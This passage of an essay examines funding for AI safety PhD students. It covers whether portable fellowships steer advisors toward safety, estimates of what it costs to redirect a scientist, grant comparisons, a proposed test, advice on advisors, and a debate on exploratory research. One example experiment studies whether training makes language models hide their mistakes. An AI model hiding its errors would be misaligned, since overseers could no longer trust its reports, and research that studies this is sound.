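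Liang also received safety grants himself. Besides the awards already described, Open Philanthropy paid him $25,000 to plan the 2017 project. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark* records another $2,937,000 for him to lead a test of language models' hacking abilities. Altogether, safety funders committed about $6 million to work he led. He was therefore paid to do much of his later safety research without Steinhardt.

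However, the grants may partly reflect Steinhardt's influence. A student can help an advisor win a grant by producing early results or introducing the advisor to a funder. Steinhardt has been a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, which is a possible connection but does not show that he helped Liang get the grants. If a fellow did lead an advisor to a grant, the grant would be part of the fellow's effect, and subtracting it would understate the fellow's influence.

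Liang's record is compatible with a student having steered him toward safety. The grants and GPT-3 are better documented influences, and they could account for most of the change after 2016. They explain less about why he first took up the subject, and a student like Steinhardt could have had the most influence there.

### What it costs to redirect a scientist

In *Advancing the Science of Science*, Martialay describes a study that found that few scientists leave their original subject, and that those who do move gradually and tend to take favorite topics with them. A fellow who wants to steer an advisor toward safety is therefore trying to bring about an unusual change.

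The economist Kyle Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimated how much money it takes to move scientists toward a topic. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for projects on a narrow topic, such as pediatric brain tumors. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

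Myers estimated the price of changing research direction by looking at which scientists applied for funding. For each call, he measured how much money was available and how similar each scientist's earlier work was to the topic. If scientists compete for money in a familiar area but ignore the same amount in an unfamiliar one, their choices show how much the change would cost them. He estimated that a scientist would expect about $4 million to change their research by 30%, a common amount in his data. An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost of a fairly small shift (one standard deviation) at an extra $1 million a year, four times the usual funding.

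A portable fellowship saves an advisor much less than that. At MIT's 2025 rates, five years of a research assistant would cost about $440,000, or one-ninth of $4 million. Myers didn't show that the cost of changing direction rises in proportion to the size of the change, but if it does, that saving would pay for a change of only about 3%. An advisor is unlikely to redirect a whole lab for that amount, although it may be plenty to get permission for one student's project.

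The comparison may understate how much fellows can move advisors. Myers studied biomedical scientists, who may have to replace equipment and staff when they change topic. A machine learning professor can often use the same computers and many of the same methods. A fellow also does some of the work of changing direction, such as learning the literature and building the first experiments, so the professor needs less compensation to switch. Myers's estimate doesn't measure how much this help is worth.

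His results do suggest which professors a fellow is most likely to influence. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the similarity between a call and a scientist's earlier work mattered much more than the money. Being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. So a fellow would have a better chance of influencing a professor who studies robustness than one who designs computer chips. But the robustness professor is also more likely to move toward safety without a fellow, which makes the fellow's effect harder to measure.

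Paying researchers to change direction may still be good value. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, and their higher productivity may more than make up for the extra cost. A safety funder might likewise pay a lot to attract a very good professor.

*Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) also found that grants change what scientists study. It compared scientists who won clean energy grants from the US Department of Energy or NSF with scientists with similar past work who did not. After the award, the winners' papers moved closer to the grant's topic. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an energy agency that explicitly tries to attract newcomers, and smaller for NSF's general calls. Matching on past work can't rule out that some winners were already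 planning to change subject. The difference between the programs is discouraging for a single fellowship, which invites a student into safety research and asks the professor only to support that student.

### What it costs to get another dissertation

A funder that can't redirect many professors may still be able to get more students to do the research. The economist Eugenie Dugoua and her colleagues have studied this in energy research, building on Romer's argument that governments should pay attention to the supply of scientists.

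Every year, the US Department of Energy requests a budget for each technology, and Congress often provides a different amount. In 2011, for example, Congress funded an unconventional fossil fuel program that the department hadn't proposed. Some of these differences result from political bargaining, so researchers can use them to study the effect of extra money even when a technology hasn't become more promising. In *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?*, Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues (2025) predicted each year's budget from the department's request and the political situation, and counted any difference from the actual budget as an unexpected gain or loss. They then added up these gains and losses over time and compared the totals with the number of dissertations on each technology.

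Their preliminary estimate is that 10% more funding produces 2% to 4% more dissertations, at a cost of $3 million to $6 million for each additional one. The method assumes that Congress knows no more than the department about which technologies are promising. It also depends on searching dissertation titles and abstracts for energy terms. When the researchers tested those terms on patents, the search found only 36% of the energy patents, and 62% of its results were energy patents.

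With a $40,000 stipend, MIT's full tuition and the $10,000 research fund, a Buterin fellowship would cost about $520,000 over five years. That is less than the cost per additional dissertation in energy, but energy funding also paid for equipment, experiments and work outside universities. Some fellows would also have written a safety dissertation without the fellowship. If only one fellow in ten wrote one because of the fellowship, each additional safety dissertation would cost $5.2 million, which is within the range for energy. If half did, each would cost about $1 million.

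The value of a single fellowship depends mainly on what the student would have studied without it, so the award can be worthwhile even if the student doesn't influence an advisor. This matters because the energy studies give some reason to expect funding to increase the number of researchers, while the evidence that students redirect professors is mostly anecdotal.

### Paying the student or paying the professor

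Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) is a large-scale example of paying researchers directly. The funder expected to spend about $40 million over five months on technical safety research in 21 areas, and invited applications even from people who had "barely thought about" the topics. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for salaries and computing, or help a new professor start a lab. At $520,000 each, $40 million would pay for about 77 fellowships, roughly five times the number of students who have held the Buterin award.

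Grants to individual professors vary widely in size. Open Philanthropy's *Cornell University AI Safety Research* supported Lionel Levine's work on alignment and safety. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University AI Alignment Research Barrett and Viteri* funded both a professor, Clark Barrett, and a student, Scott Viteri.

| Funding | Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Buterin fellowship at MIT's 2025 rates | About $520,000 | One student for five years |
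| Barrett and Viteri, Stanford | $153,820 | Alignment research by a professor and a named student |
| Levine, Cornell | $342,645 | A professor's alignment and safety research |
| Liang, Stanford, from 2017 | $1,337,600 | Research by a professor and about three students over four years |

Liang's 2017 grant is the closest comparison. If it fully supported three students, it cost about $111,000 per student each year, close to the $104,000 for a Buterin fellow at MIT. Liang also planned to spend a fifth of his research time on the project, whereas a fellowship includes no such plan from the advisor. An advisor who signs the Buterin confirmation promises to support the student's work, but that support can take very little time.

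The grant also gave Open Philanthropy a continuing relationship with Liang. The funder planned to discuss the research with him in depth every six months and decide whether to renew when the grant ended. It disagreed with him about which problems mattered most, but chose to keep his options open and discuss the disagreements. He had already persuaded one of its staff that a line of research was useful. These conversations could change either side's mind without a PhD student having to bring up the subject.

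Students paid from the grant, however, lose the independence that a portable fellowship gives. A professor may also relabel existing work to fit a call for safety proposals. Myers found a real change in what grant winners published, so relabeling can't be the whole explanation in biomedical research. Relabeling could be easier in AI safety, though, because people disagree about what belongs in the field.

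Paying professors also works only if they apply. A fellow can approach professors who would never read a call for safety proposals, and the claim that students get professors interested in safety is most persuasive for this group. A compromise, modeled on the joint grant to Barrett and Viteri, would be for the funder to pay for both the student's project and the professor's part in it. A funder could also offer an advisor a small grant after a fellow's first project goes well. The fellow would have done some of the work of introducing the topic, and the grant would give the professor a reason to continue after the fellow leaves.

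If a funder mainly wants to change what professors study, current evidence favors funding the professors directly over funding portable fellowships. Several studies have found that scientists' work moves toward the topics of their grants, but nobody seems to have measured a similar shift among fellows' advisors.

### How to test for steering

A researcher could measure such a shift by counting the advisor's safety papers that the fellow did not help write. For each advisor, the researcher would divide that number by the total number of papers without the fellow, first for the five years before the fellow arrived and then for the years afterward. The change should be compared with the change for similar professors who had no fellow:

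effect = (advisor's later share − earlier share) − (colleagues' later share − earlier share)

Suppose an advisor's share rises from 5% to 20%, while the share for similar colleagues rises from 5% to 14%. The advisor's share rose by 15 percentage points and the colleagues' by 9, so the fellow's estimated effect is 6 points. Without the comparison to colleagues, that estimate would include the growth of the whole field.

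The researcher should match colleagues to the advisor on their characteristics before the fellow arrived: subfield, seniority, use of language models, safety grants and how close their work was to safety. The researcher should not match on grants won afterward, because the fellow may have helped win them. Reporting results both for all advisors and for those who received no later safety grant would be more informative, though the second group might be unusual.

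Someone also has to decide which papers count as safety research. Readers could judge titles and abstracts with authors and dates hidden, using both a broad definition that includes robustness and a narrow one limited to catastrophic risk. If the effect appeared only under the broad definition, the advisor might have been following a trend across machine learning.

The count should continue for at least five years after the fellow leaves, since the changes Myers measured faded after four to five years. Research funding can also be slow to show results. In *Using Scientific Publications to Evaluate Government R&D Spending*, Popp (2015) found that an extra $1 million for energy research led to one or two more publications, with delays of up to ten years. Machine learning papers usually appear faster, but an advisor still has to recruit new students and finish existing projects before a change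 of direction shows.

Even with good matching, a serious problem would remain, because a professor who agrees to supervise a safety student may already be getting interested in safety. The researcher could reduce this problem by comparing fellows' advisors with professors who had agreed to supervise short-listed applicants who narrowly missed the award. Some of those applicants would have done safety research with the same professors on other funding, so the comparison would show the effect of the fellowship, which could be smaller than the effect of having a safety student at all.

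The Buterin program is too small for a good test by itself. Of the 11 fellows with known advisors, seven had one who was clearly or probably already working on safety, which leaves at most four advisors to study. Suppose, for illustration, that changes in advisors' shares typically differ from the average change by 15 percentage points. A study comparing four advisors with five colleagues each would then have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it were at least about 23 points. With 20 advisors, that minimum would fall to about 10 points.

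The Open Phil AI Fellowship could supply more cases. Of the 29 fellows outside the shared group whose advisors it named, 23 had no advisor on the Future of Life Institute's 2026 list. Many of those fellows weren't doing safety research, so the researcher would first have to identify those who were. But the early classes began in 2018, long enough ago to see what many of the advisors did next. Their publication records are public, so a first version of the study wouldn't need either funder's cooperation.

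## What can funding not do when the advisor is not interested?

A fellow whose advisor never becomes interested in safety can still finish a good PhD. But the fellow will have to look elsewhere for some of the help other students get from their advisors, and a stipend pays for only part of that help.

### What an advisor supplies besides money

Most machine learning professors can give useful technical feedback on a safety project, such as pointing out a missing control condition or a gap in a proof. Judging whether the project is worth doing takes more specialized knowledge. Lewis Hammond, who wrote a guide for safety PhD students, thinks much of the difficulty of research lies in choosing the question. He has seen very able students fail to read enough earlier work, and he advises beginners to assume that somebody has already tried their idea. An advisor who doesn't follow the safety literature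 could let a student spend six months repeating a paper that a better-informed advisor might have named in the first meeting.

Advisors also write reference letters and, if they like a project, tell other people about it. Hammond's ideal advisor mentions the student's research in their own talks. He argues that students without a famous supervisor or co-author have to work hard to get anyone to notice their papers.

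The rest of the research group can matter as much as the advisor. In a 2021 discussion with Freedman and Casper, Hammond said that a busy or well-known professor may leave most of the supervision to senior people in the lab, such as postdoctoral researchers. He wished he had found out more about them before choosing. In such a group, a student could get good advice on safety even if the professor had none to offer.

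The advisor also has a say in whether the student graduates. In a US department, the advisor usually chairs the committee that approves the thesis. In the UK, independent examiners decide, but the supervisor usually helps choose them.

An uninterested advisor still has some reason to help. Machine learning advisors are usually co-authors on their students' papers, so they benefit from a successful paper on any subject. This gives them a reason to improve the experiments and the writing, but also to prefer projects that a conference is likely to accept soon.

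### How much computing $10,000 buys

Buterin fellows get a $10,000 research fund that has to cover both travel and computing. Whether that is enough depends mostly on the kind of experiment. The following example uses assumed prices and sizes.

Suppose a student wants to know whether a training method makes language models more likely to hide their mistakes. She retrains a model that anyone can download under five conditions, running each condition four times to check that the differences aren't due to chance. Each of the 20 runs uses eight GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing) for 12 hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, the total of 1,920 GPU-hours would cost $5,760. Repeating the study on a second model of the same size would bring the cost to $11,520, more than the whole fund, before she pays for any failed runs or conferences.

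Testing a finished model is much cheaper. If a company charged $10 per million tokens (words or parts of words) to use its model, she could run 5,000 conversations of 10,000 tokens each for $500. Conceptual research needs almost no computing.

An advisor with a computer cluster could let the student run the larger study at little extra cost, unless a grant reserves the machines for other work. Without that access, she might choose a question because she can afford to answer it. Her budget would then limit her choice of topic, even though the fellowship had freed her from the advisor's grant.

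### Three uninterested advisors

The student's losses depend on why the advisor isn't interested. An advisor may be happy to let the student work on safety but know nothing about it, may want the student to do something else, or may think safety research is a mistake. Nobody has tracked safety students under each kind of advisor, so the table shows what seems likely.

| What the student needs | Permissive but uninformed | Wants other work | Opposed |
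|---|---|---|---|
| Technical feedback | Good on methods | Good on the advisor's project | Little |
| Judgment of safety problems | None | Little | None the student can rely on |
| Reference letter | Warm, but vague about the research | Strong if the advisor's project goes well | Weak |
| Computing | Usually available | Available for the advisor's project | Doubtful |
| Help from the lab | On methods | On shared projects | Informal |
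| Approval of the thesis | Likely | Likely if it includes the advisor's project | At risk |

A student with a permissive but uninformed advisor may not notice for a long time that anything is missing. The meetings are friendly and the experiments are competent, but nobody asks whether we could learn anything from the results about a more capable system. Casper recommended filling this gap by picking a subfield, reading and taking notes on 40 or 50 papers, and then writing something that brings them together, such as a survey. He thought the student would then understand the subfield about as well as researchers active in it, and said he would trade any class he had taken for one of these projects. Such a project probably does help a student avoid repeating old work, but it is less likely to replace an experienced researcher's sense of which ideas tend to fail.

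If the advisor wants the student to work on something other than safety, the student mainly loses time. Hammond recommends having one main project and one side project at any time. If the advisor's project becomes the main one, the student can work on safety only in the remaining time. A fellow who spent three days of a five-day week on the advisor's project would be using about $310,000 of a $520,000 fellowship for research the funder did not choose. The Buterin fellowship's restrictions on research topics would often prohibit this.

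Still, this advisor may be easier to work with than the table suggests. According to Hammond's guide, a thesis should have about two or three major contributions, and these don't need to fit together closely. A student could make one contribution to the advisor's research and the others to safety. This works best if the projects share methods, so that time spent on one also helps with the others.

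An opposed advisor would probably turn the student down at the start, as in the earlier example. This problem is more likely to arise later, after the student changes topic or an advisor who accepted them for the money loses patience. Outside money then helps mainly by making it easier for the student to leave. A Buterin fellow may even risk losing the award if their advisor turns against the work.

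### Would a professor admit to being uninterested?

A student who relies on a professor's stated support needs to know whether the professor means it. Two people experienced in training safety researchers disagreed about this in a 2024 online debate over what kinds of people the field needed.

Ryan Kidd is co-executive director of MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, and also gives out grants through the funding platform Manifund. Someone writing under the name tsvibt had argued for giving talented young people several years of money, with little evaluation, to look for new approaches to the hardest problems in alignment. Kidd replied that this sounded like funding more exploratory PhDs in AI safety, and offered to consider requests from students who wanted to do one.

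tsvibt thought the Buterin fellowship's confirmation rule showed what was wrong with this idea. He called the rule reasonable, even necessary, but said that academics have an incentive to be dishonest if it gets them money for students. He knew of about a dozen of the professors on the Future of Life Institute's list, and guessed that perhaps one and a half of them would happily support a student doing truly exploratory work. He added that he could be wrong. Another participant went through the list and could happily recommend three or four professors, provided that they agreed in advance to the exploratory aims and did not insist on publications. About ten others seemed possible but not ideal.

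tsvibt also objected to the fellowship's request for a technical specification of the proposed research, because a student looking for a new approach cannot specify it beforehand. He wanted funders to state explicitly that journals, conferences and professors are unable to judge success at this kind of research. A student could show such a statement to an advisor at the start, which might prevent a misunderstanding. It would not change what the university requires for a degree.

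Kidd argued that a PhD can leave a student very free. He endorsed a description of the PhD as three to five years of nearly guaranteed funding, during which a student with a hands-off advisor can work on almost any topic and has time to try two or more ambitious research agendas. He thought a funding guarantee such as the Buterin award reduced the danger that others would steer exploratory research. tsvibt answered that this would work only for students who could ignore the opinions of everyone around them, including their funder and advisor.

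### Testing the two arguments

tsvibt is right about the incentive, since an indifferent advisor like the one in the earlier example gets the saving from a Buterin fellow only if he vouches for the research. But nobody has shown that professors actually give false confirmations. Most of the Buterin fellows with known advisors chose professors who already seemed to be working on safety and so had little need to pretend.

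A professor can also sincerely support safety research and still disappoint the student. She might expect a conference paper every year, while the student wants to spend two years working out what it means for an AI system to have a goal. Both projects count as safety research, so she could honestly say she supports it. This mismatch seems a more likely problem than lying, and the student can find out about it by asking.

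David Krueger, who advised the Buterin fellow Usman Anwar, did well by tsvibt's own standard, accounting for about 0.7 of the one and a half professors in tsvibt's guess. When Krueger led a group at Cambridge, he had no single research agenda and tried to help his seven PhD students pursue their own. Even so, the participant who had gone through the faculty list thought the group did useful work but was very unlikely to find new approaches to the core problems. A student there would be surrounded by people who weren't doing exploratory research.

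The engineering interviews partly support both sides. Malik's experience fits Kidd's case for the PhD, though Jenny's shows the danger of a hands-off advisor. Hannah and Jamal mostly stayed close to their advisors' plans, which fits tsvibt's point that a student has to resist other people's expectations as well as their control over money. None of these students was doing the kind of research tsvibt had in mind.

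Kidd and tsvibt also agreed on more than their exchange suggests. Kidd said that even with far more money to give away, he wasn't sure he would offer no-questions-asked stipends for one to three years, because the recipients might lack mentorship, useful feedback or access to leading AI models. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, he calls independent research "usually a bad bet" and wants most new safety researchers to work in teams. Yet he says tsvibt made a good point about short grants, and he would like some researchers to have a year or two of unconditional funding.

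Much of their disagreement comes from wanting to fund different kinds of research. Students working on interpretability, robustness or experiments on model behavior get regular feedback from results and reviewers. A mainstream professor can check their methods, and a series of papers is a reasonable sign of progress. For this research, Kidd's case for the PhD is strong if someone helps the student choose the problem.

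Conceptual alignment research fits tsvibt's argument better. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, he writes that nobody is close to knowing how to go about finding a way to align artificial general intelligence (AGI). If he is right, a safety specialist might be little better than any other professor at judging the student's ideas, so the student loses less from an uninformed advisor. Pressure to publish does more harm, because it pushes the student toward questions with quick answers. Unmentored students might still do poorly. tsvibt has worked on the problem for about a decade and has mentored others "with unknown success."

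Some mathematical and philosophical research falls between these cases. An advisor in logic or probability theory can tell whether a proof is correct, though perhaps not whether the theorem matters for safety. Participants on both sides of the debate thought a student might do useful work in a mathematics department, depending on the student's own taste in problems and on whether the department was good for original research.

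### A good advisor or a safety specialist?

In the 2021 discussion, the students mostly thought that finding a good advisor mattered more than finding one who specialized in safety. Casper said many universities had professors doing relevant research without calling it AI safety, and that the main difference was often how they framed the problem. Pablo Moreno, whose university had almost nobody who knew about AI safety, put good supervision first because it can prevent burnout. He also looked for a supervisor who was open to new topics and would let a student attend safety camps and conferences.

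Hammond gave the firmest version of the advice, saying students should "fairly strongly prioritise" good advisors and projects over relevance to safety. But he was at least partly answering a different question, because his example was undergraduates, who need research experience to get into a competitive graduate program. A PhD student who already has a place and five years of funding has less need to put off the subject they care about.

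Four students gave these opinions on November 7, 2021, and the field has grown a great deal since. More professors now know something about safety, so fewer students should have to choose between a good supervisor and an informed one. But the literature has also grown, so an uninformed advisor is a bigger handicap than in 2021.

Growth has not ended the shortage of people who can supervise. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), based partly on a conversation with Kidd, describes research management as a substantial bottleneck in technical safety research. Research managers need to know the research, get on well with people and have managed others before. Students need similar qualities in an advisor, although 80,000 Hours was writing about jobs across the field, not university supervision. Companies also hire away some of the professors who would supervise safety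 students.

The students' ranking still makes sense for someone choosing between a careless specialist and a careful professor whose methods suit the project. It makes much less sense if the careful professor works in an unrelated area, because the student would get no expert judgment of the problem and little help with the methods.

### What the student can do about it

A co-advisor is the most complete remedy, because a second professor can offer judgment, write a reference letter and vote on the thesis. Co-advising is fairly common among the Buterin fellows, where at least three of the 11 with known advisors (Bailey, Jin and Yin) had more than one. The student should arrange this early and check that the two advisors want compatible things.

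Outside collaborators are easier to find but have fewer obligations. Casper had written two papers with someone he had never met in person, and thought the pandemic had made remote collaboration easier. A student can also rent a desk at a safety research office in a city such as Berkeley, Boston or London, if the university is close enough. Collaborators can judge ideas, share code and write a letter about the project, but they cannot approve the thesis and may stop replying when their own deadlines approach.

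A student can try to win over a professor who wants other work by presenting a safety question as a problem that already exists. Casper advised students to be as good at discussing self-driving cars and biased models as they are at discussing AGI. Freedman suggested pitching an idea as an extension of the professor's recent papers. Such a pitch is honest if the same experiment bears on both problems. For example, a method for detecting when a model is unsure of its answer could help with medical software today and with more capable systems later.

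If a student offers an uninterested advisor a near-term version of a safety project, that version may slowly become the whole project. A student who promises safer self-driving cars, for example, may spend three years working on pedestrian safety. For Buterin fellows, the near-term version may also fail to meet the funder's definition of existential safety. Conceptual research may have no near-term version that a student could honestly offer.

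Some students instead put off safety research and learn methods they can use later. Hammond knew several people who were doing PhDs in AI for this reason, and Moreno suggested learning about reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards) and large language models. This approach suits a student who wants a safety job after graduating and whose best available advisor has no interest in safety. The Open Phil fellowship allowed it, but the Buterin fellowship does not.

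Delaying safety work leaves less time for it in a short PhD. Hammond, about halfway through his PhD in the UK, already thought it was far too short, with little chance of an extension. If a student spends two years learning methods, a three-and-a-half-year degree leaves 18 months for safety, compared with three years in a five-year degree. In his guide, Hammond also warns students against justifying a project merely on the grounds that it "might help with safety." A student can guard against this by writing down at the start what the methods are for and when the safety project will begin.

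Transferring to another advisor or university makes sense if the current advisor opposes the student's research, or wants different work and refuses any compromise. It is a poor choice if the advisor is helpful but uninformed, because a co-advisor or collaborator could provide most of the missing expertise, and the student wouldn't have to abandon projects or apply for a new place.

### Can a short program supply the missing supervision?

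Short safety programs offer another source of mentorship, and some PhD students already use them. Kidd reports that 11 of the 90 participants in one recent round of MATS were partway through a PhD. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors, which suggests interest in mentoring but doesn't show how many of them were good at it.

Technology companies run similar programs. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship lasts from September 2026 to February 2027, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research*. It gives outside researchers a stipend, technical support and access to OpenAI's models, and expects them to produce work such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Anthropic's fellows program provides money, computing power and mentorship. Google and its DeepMind unit place students on research teams for several months.

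Six months in such a program could be very useful for a PhD student with an uninformed advisor. The student could test a research question on people who know the field, leave with a paper that becomes a thesis chapter, and gain a referee who understands the work. Access to models and computing could also allow experiments that would exhaust a $10,000 fund. The company programs fit experimental research much better than conceptual research. OpenAI's priorities, for instance, include overseeing AI agents and preventing severe misuse.

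But six months is a tenth of a five-year PhD. After that, the student goes back to the same advisor, and the program's mentors have no say in the degree. An advisor who wants other work may also refuse to let the student go, as one of the engineering fellows found. Campus Technology doesn't report whether OpenAI accepts enrolled PhD students or lets them keep another stipend. A student should get both answers in writing before applying, and should ask the university and the original funder about their rules. The student should also find out who will own the code and whether the company can delay publication, since the thesis may depend on both the code and the published work.

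### Questions to ask before accepting

Asking a professor "Do you support AI safety research?" is unlikely to reveal much, since the polite answer and the financially convenient answer are both yes. Questions about particular decisions are harder to answer vaguely. Freedman noted that some professors don't want to hear from students before admission, so the student should check the professor's website first. A student with an offer can ask the professor:

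- Which parts of my project could you advise me on, and who would help with the rest? Would you accept that person as a co-advisor?
- What would you want me to do if I had no paper after two years?
- How much of my week would go to your projects?
- Could most of my thesis be about safety, and who would judge it?
- May I use the group's computers for work outside your grants?
- Would you let me spend six months in a research program elsewhere?
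- Do you expect to stay at this university until I finish?

Moreno recommended asking a professor's current students how happy they are and how much freedom they have. They know how the professor behaves when a project goes badly, and they have less reason to make the group sound attractive. It is best to talk to them without the professor present, and to include at least one student with outside funding. Useful questions for them include:

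- Who supervises you from week to week, and how long do you wait for comments on a draft?
- Do students with their own money get as much attention as research assistants?
- Has anyone worked on a topic the professor didn't choose? What happened when it went badly?
- What does the professor do when someone can't reproduce a result?
- Has anyone left the group, and did the professor write them a good reference?
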